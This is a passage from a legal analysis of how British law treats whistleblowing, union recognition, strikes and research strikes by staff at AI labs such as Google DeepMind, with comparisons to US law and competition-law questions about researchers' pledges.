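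Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators. AIWI found no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint. In October, OpenAI published a policy that recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies and prohibits retaliation. AIWI's main criticism is that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

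In a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, only Anthropic received full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure what companies have published, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat an employee who spoke out.

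These changes make it easier to criticize a company but do little for researchers who want to check whether a company is keeping a pledge. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. A researcher who leaves OpenAI today can probably call its plans reckless in public, but she cannot tell a friend at Anthropic when OpenAI's next training run begins.

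## How British law treats the same conduct

A British union needs a ballot and the right kind of dispute before it can safely call a strike. Once it has both, its members can refuse only part of their work and keep their legal protection, which American employees generally cannot do. Staff at Google DeepMind in London may be the first at a leading AI lab to test these rules.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

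The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. In early May 2026, days after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition. A company that recognizes a union has to bargain with it, and the union represents a whole group of staff in those negotiations. The union said 98% were in favor. Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members voted, so the figure is weak evidence of what the rest of the office wants.

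The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to management. The staff want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge, create an independent ethics oversight body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering "research strikes". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* explains that they would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

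Google declined to bargain voluntarily over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks failed. A CWU official complained that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, summarizing a WIRED report). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognize a union.

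WIRED reported that about 1,000 staff were covered, all in product-focused roles. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the London office at 1,200 staff and wrote on 1 December that they would vote soon. A ballot was likely but not certain, because a panel must first decide whether to accept the application (Central Arbitration Committee, *Part 1 Employer Response*, 2026), and at least 10% of the group must already be union members.

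If most of the group are members, the panel can order recognition without a vote. It did this for journalists at Politico in May 2026, about six months after their union applied, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the committee declared that the union was not entitled to it. A web search found no decision on the DeepMind application by early December.

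Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers argue staff could bargain only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. They are mostly right about compulsory bargaining, because the committee can impose it only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. But a British union can call a strike without being recognised, and it can strike over many other subjects. The DeepMind unions could therefore lose before the committee and still call a strike over the right to refuse projects.

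### The immunity that makes strikes lawful

English law gives workers no right to strike, as Ludlow (2022) explains in *Industrial Action*. Strikers usually break their employment contracts, and anyone who persuades them to strike commits a civil wrong by inducing the breach. Parliament has made organizers immune from being sued for this, but only if they act "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute".

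The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed matters, such as terms of employment, physical working conditions, dismissals, discipline, and how an employer divides work. The list does not include what a company makes or whom it sells to. A union also loses the immunity if it fails to hold a proper ballot or give the employer notice.

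Without the immunity, the employer can ask the High Court for an injunction, often within days, and can sue for damages. The law caps damages against the largest unions at £1 million per claim but sets no cap for individual organizers. No court may order an employee to go back to work.

### The Cup Final and the conscience clause

*BBC v. Hearn* (1977) is the closest British case to a refusal over an AI product. The BBC planned to broadcast the FA Cup Final by satellite to countries including South Africa. The broadcasting staff's union opposed apartheid and threatened to stop the transmission. The BBC sued the union's general secretary, Tony Hearn, and the Court of Appeal granted an injunction just before the match. The judges found no trade dispute, because the staff objected to where the broadcast was going and had not asked for any change to their jobs.

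Lord Denning suggested that the union could instead have asked the BBC for a contract clause saying that its members did not have to take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, he said, that might have been a trade dispute. The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects closely resembles his suggestion.

His suggestion is less reliable now. In 1977 a dispute only had to be "connected with" a listed matter, but in 1982 Parliament introduced the stricter "wholly or mainly" test. That same year, in a case about a boycotted ship, Lord Cross wrote that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by insisting that the employer add suitable terms to its contracts.

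*Mercury v. Scott-Garner* (1983) shows how the stricter test works. Engineers at British Telecom refused to connect a new private competitor to the company's network, and their union said it was protecting jobs. The Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly about the government's plan to end British Telecom's monopoly. It noted that the union had not relied on its job security agreement with the company, the obvious step if jobs were the main concern.

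But staff can win if they object to a specific assignment. In *P v. NASUWT* (2003), teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had readmitted, and the pupil sued their union. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was a trade dispute, because the teachers and the school disagreed about whether they had to teach him. A DeepMind engineer told to work on a military contract could make a similar argument, as could a researcher at Lab A told to work on a large training run.

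A political motive does not necessarily remove the immunity either. In 1998 a judge blocked strikes by hospital staff because he thought they had "a wholly political flavour", as Old Square Chambers recounts. The staff's union opposed the private financing of a new hospital, but it was striking for guarantees about employment terms. The Court of Appeal accepted that a union could pursue such guarantees while also opposing the policy. It still upheld the judge's injunction, because the guarantees concerned workers' terms with future employers.

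A DeepMind strike only for the right to refuse projects would therefore have a good claim to immunity. A strike to make Google end its military contracts would probably not be immune, for the same reason as the threat to the Cup Final broadcast. If staff struck for all their demands, a court would have to decide which one the dispute was mainly about. Google would quote the CWU official who said staff were in a strong position to demand that it "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts". The union's best answer would be to show that it would call off the strike if Google granted the right to refuse, even if the military contracts continued.

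As in America, the researchers at Labs A, B and C would be much safer asking for a contract clause than for a cap on training runs. The difference matters more in Britain, because an organizer who demands only the cap cannot rely on any equivalent of *Apex* and could be liable for inducing colleagues to break their contracts.

### Research strikes

British law treats a research strike as industrial action short of a strike, a category that also includes go-slows and overtime bans. A union can ballot its members on this kind of action. If the action is covered by the immunity, firing people for taking part is automatically unfair dismissal. DeepMind researchers in London and California could refuse the same work on Gemini on the same day and have very different protection, because American law would probably treat the Californians' refusal as an unprotected partial strike.

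The London researchers might lose all their pay, however. In *Wiluszynski v. Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council's housing officers refused to answer questions from elected councillors for about five weeks but did the rest of their work. One officer needed only about three hours to clear the backlog afterward. The council had warned the officers that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal ruled that it could pay them nothing for the whole period. DeepMind could give its researchers the same warning. They might then prefer a full strike, since they would lose the same pay without having to work.

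### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made strikes easier to organize and safer to join. Since February 2026, unions have had to give employers 10 days' notice of industrial action instead of 14, and the mandate from a successful ballot has lasted 12 months instead of six. A union at Lab A could ballot its members on a right to decline large training runs, keep negotiating, and give notice when the lab announced the next run. Under the old six-month limit, its mandate might have expired before that announcement.

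The Act also ended a 12-week limit on strikers' automatic protection against dismissal. Ministers can now abolish the rule that at least half of the eligible members must vote in a strike ballot, although they planned to introduce electronic voting first.

The UK Supreme Court (2024) found that British law did not protect strikers from penalties short of dismissal, in the case of a care worker whose employer had suspended her over a strike. It declared this gap incompatible with the right to freedom of association, though only Parliament could change the law. The 2025 Act adds protection, but only against penalties that ministers list in regulations. It would therefore protect AI staff from receiving a smaller stock award for striking only if the list covers that penalty.

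The Act simplified recognition too. A union no longer has to show at the start that most of the staff would probably support it, and it can win the ballot with a simple majority of those who vote. Since the end of October, unions have had new rights to contact staff at work. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google had agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices.

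Parliament did not change the definition of a trade dispute or allow secondary action, so the Act does much less for people who want to coordinate across companies.

### Striking in step with San Francisco

Suppose Lab A's researchers work in London and Lab B's work in San Francisco. Each group asks its own lab for a right to decline large training runs, and both strike on the same day. The London strike is lawful if the union has held its ballot and given notice. The 1992 Act treats each employer's dispute with its staff as separate, so planning the date with the San Francisco staff does not make the London strike secondary action. But the London staff could not lawfully join a walkout that the San Francisco staff called at short notice.

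If Lab A grants the right but its staff stay on strike until Lab B does the same, they no longer have a dispute with their own employer, so the union loses its immunity. The union would also have no immunity if it called the London staff out on strike because Lab B had fired someone in San Francisco. The 1992 Act's exception for lawful picketing would not cover either strike. American law restricts secondary boycotts too, but mainly when a union wants one company to stop doing business with another, whereas the British rule can apply to a strike that is only meant to show support.

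People who work for the same group of companies may still have different employers in law. In *Dimbleby v. NUJ* (1984), the House of Lords treated two companies with the same owner as separate employers. If a British subsidiary employs DeepMind's London staff and an American company employs their colleagues in California, a London strike over how Google treats the Californians would probably be secondary action. The London staff would have a stronger case if the dispute were about a worldwide policy that also changed their duties. A trade dispute can concern events abroad if its outcome is likely to affect the jobs of those taking action in Britain.

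Lab B might also respond to a strike in San Francisco by paying Lab A's London engineers to do the strikers' work. An American union could then treat Lab A as an ally of Lab B. Britain had a similar exception until Parliament abolished it in 1990, so the London engineers would need their own dispute with Lab A, for example over the extra work.

### Competition law

British and EU competition law offer employees a simpler defense than American antitrust law does. Both prohibit restrictive agreements between "undertakings", which are people or organizations that carry on a business. In *Becu* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that employed dockworkers in the Belgian port of Ghent were not undertakings, even as a group. In *Albany*, decided the same month, it held that agreements between unions and employers to improve working conditions fall outside the prohibition. British courts generally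 still follow EU decisions from before Brexit, so a pledge among salaried researchers should fall outside the main prohibition, whatever its aim. The labs are undertakings, though, as are many self-employed consultants. Employees' support would therefore not protect a cap that the labs agreed between themselves.

Britain's criminal cartel offense is less clear, because it applies to individuals. A person can commit it by agreeing to bring about certain arrangements that limit what competing businesses produce or supply. Parliament had in mind executives who run cartels, and a prosecution of researchers seems very unlikely. Researchers would also have a defense if they never intended to hide the arrangement from customers or from the Competition and Markets Authority, so a published pledge would be safer than a secret one.

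### What is safer and riskier than in the United States

Senior staff have more legal protection in Britain than in the United States. American labor law excludes supervisors and managers, but a British research manager can join a union and take part in a protected strike on the same terms as other employees.

An individual who refuses dangerous work may also have a stronger case. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect himself "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher who refused to release a model that could help someone make a weapon would have a much better argument under this law than under section 502 in America, which concerns danger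 at the workplace. She would find it harder to show that the danger was imminent if she refused to train a model that might cause a catastrophe years later.

British employers also need a fair reason to dismiss most established staff. At present, employees usually need two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, and they can recover at most about a year's pay for their losses. From 1 January 2027, the 2025 Act reduces the wait to six months and removes the limit, which could make a large difference to people who lose valuable stock.

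Sudden walkouts are riskier for employees in Britain than in the United States. The machinists who left their cold shop in Baltimore kept their legal protection even though they had no union and gave no notice. If members of a British union strike without its authority, they normally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. If none of the strikers belongs to a union, the employer can fire all of them, though it generally cannot fire only the leaders. An informal group also has less protection before any strike, because Britain has no general equivalent of section 7 of the NLRA for nonunion staff who write a joint letter about their working conditions.

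Employees who resign can also face tighter restrictions in Britain. British courts enforce noncompete clauses that they consider reasonable, whereas California voids nearly all of them. DeepMind's contract for researchers also bans them for life from criticizing the company, according to Steinhorn. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, made the terms public, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend them.
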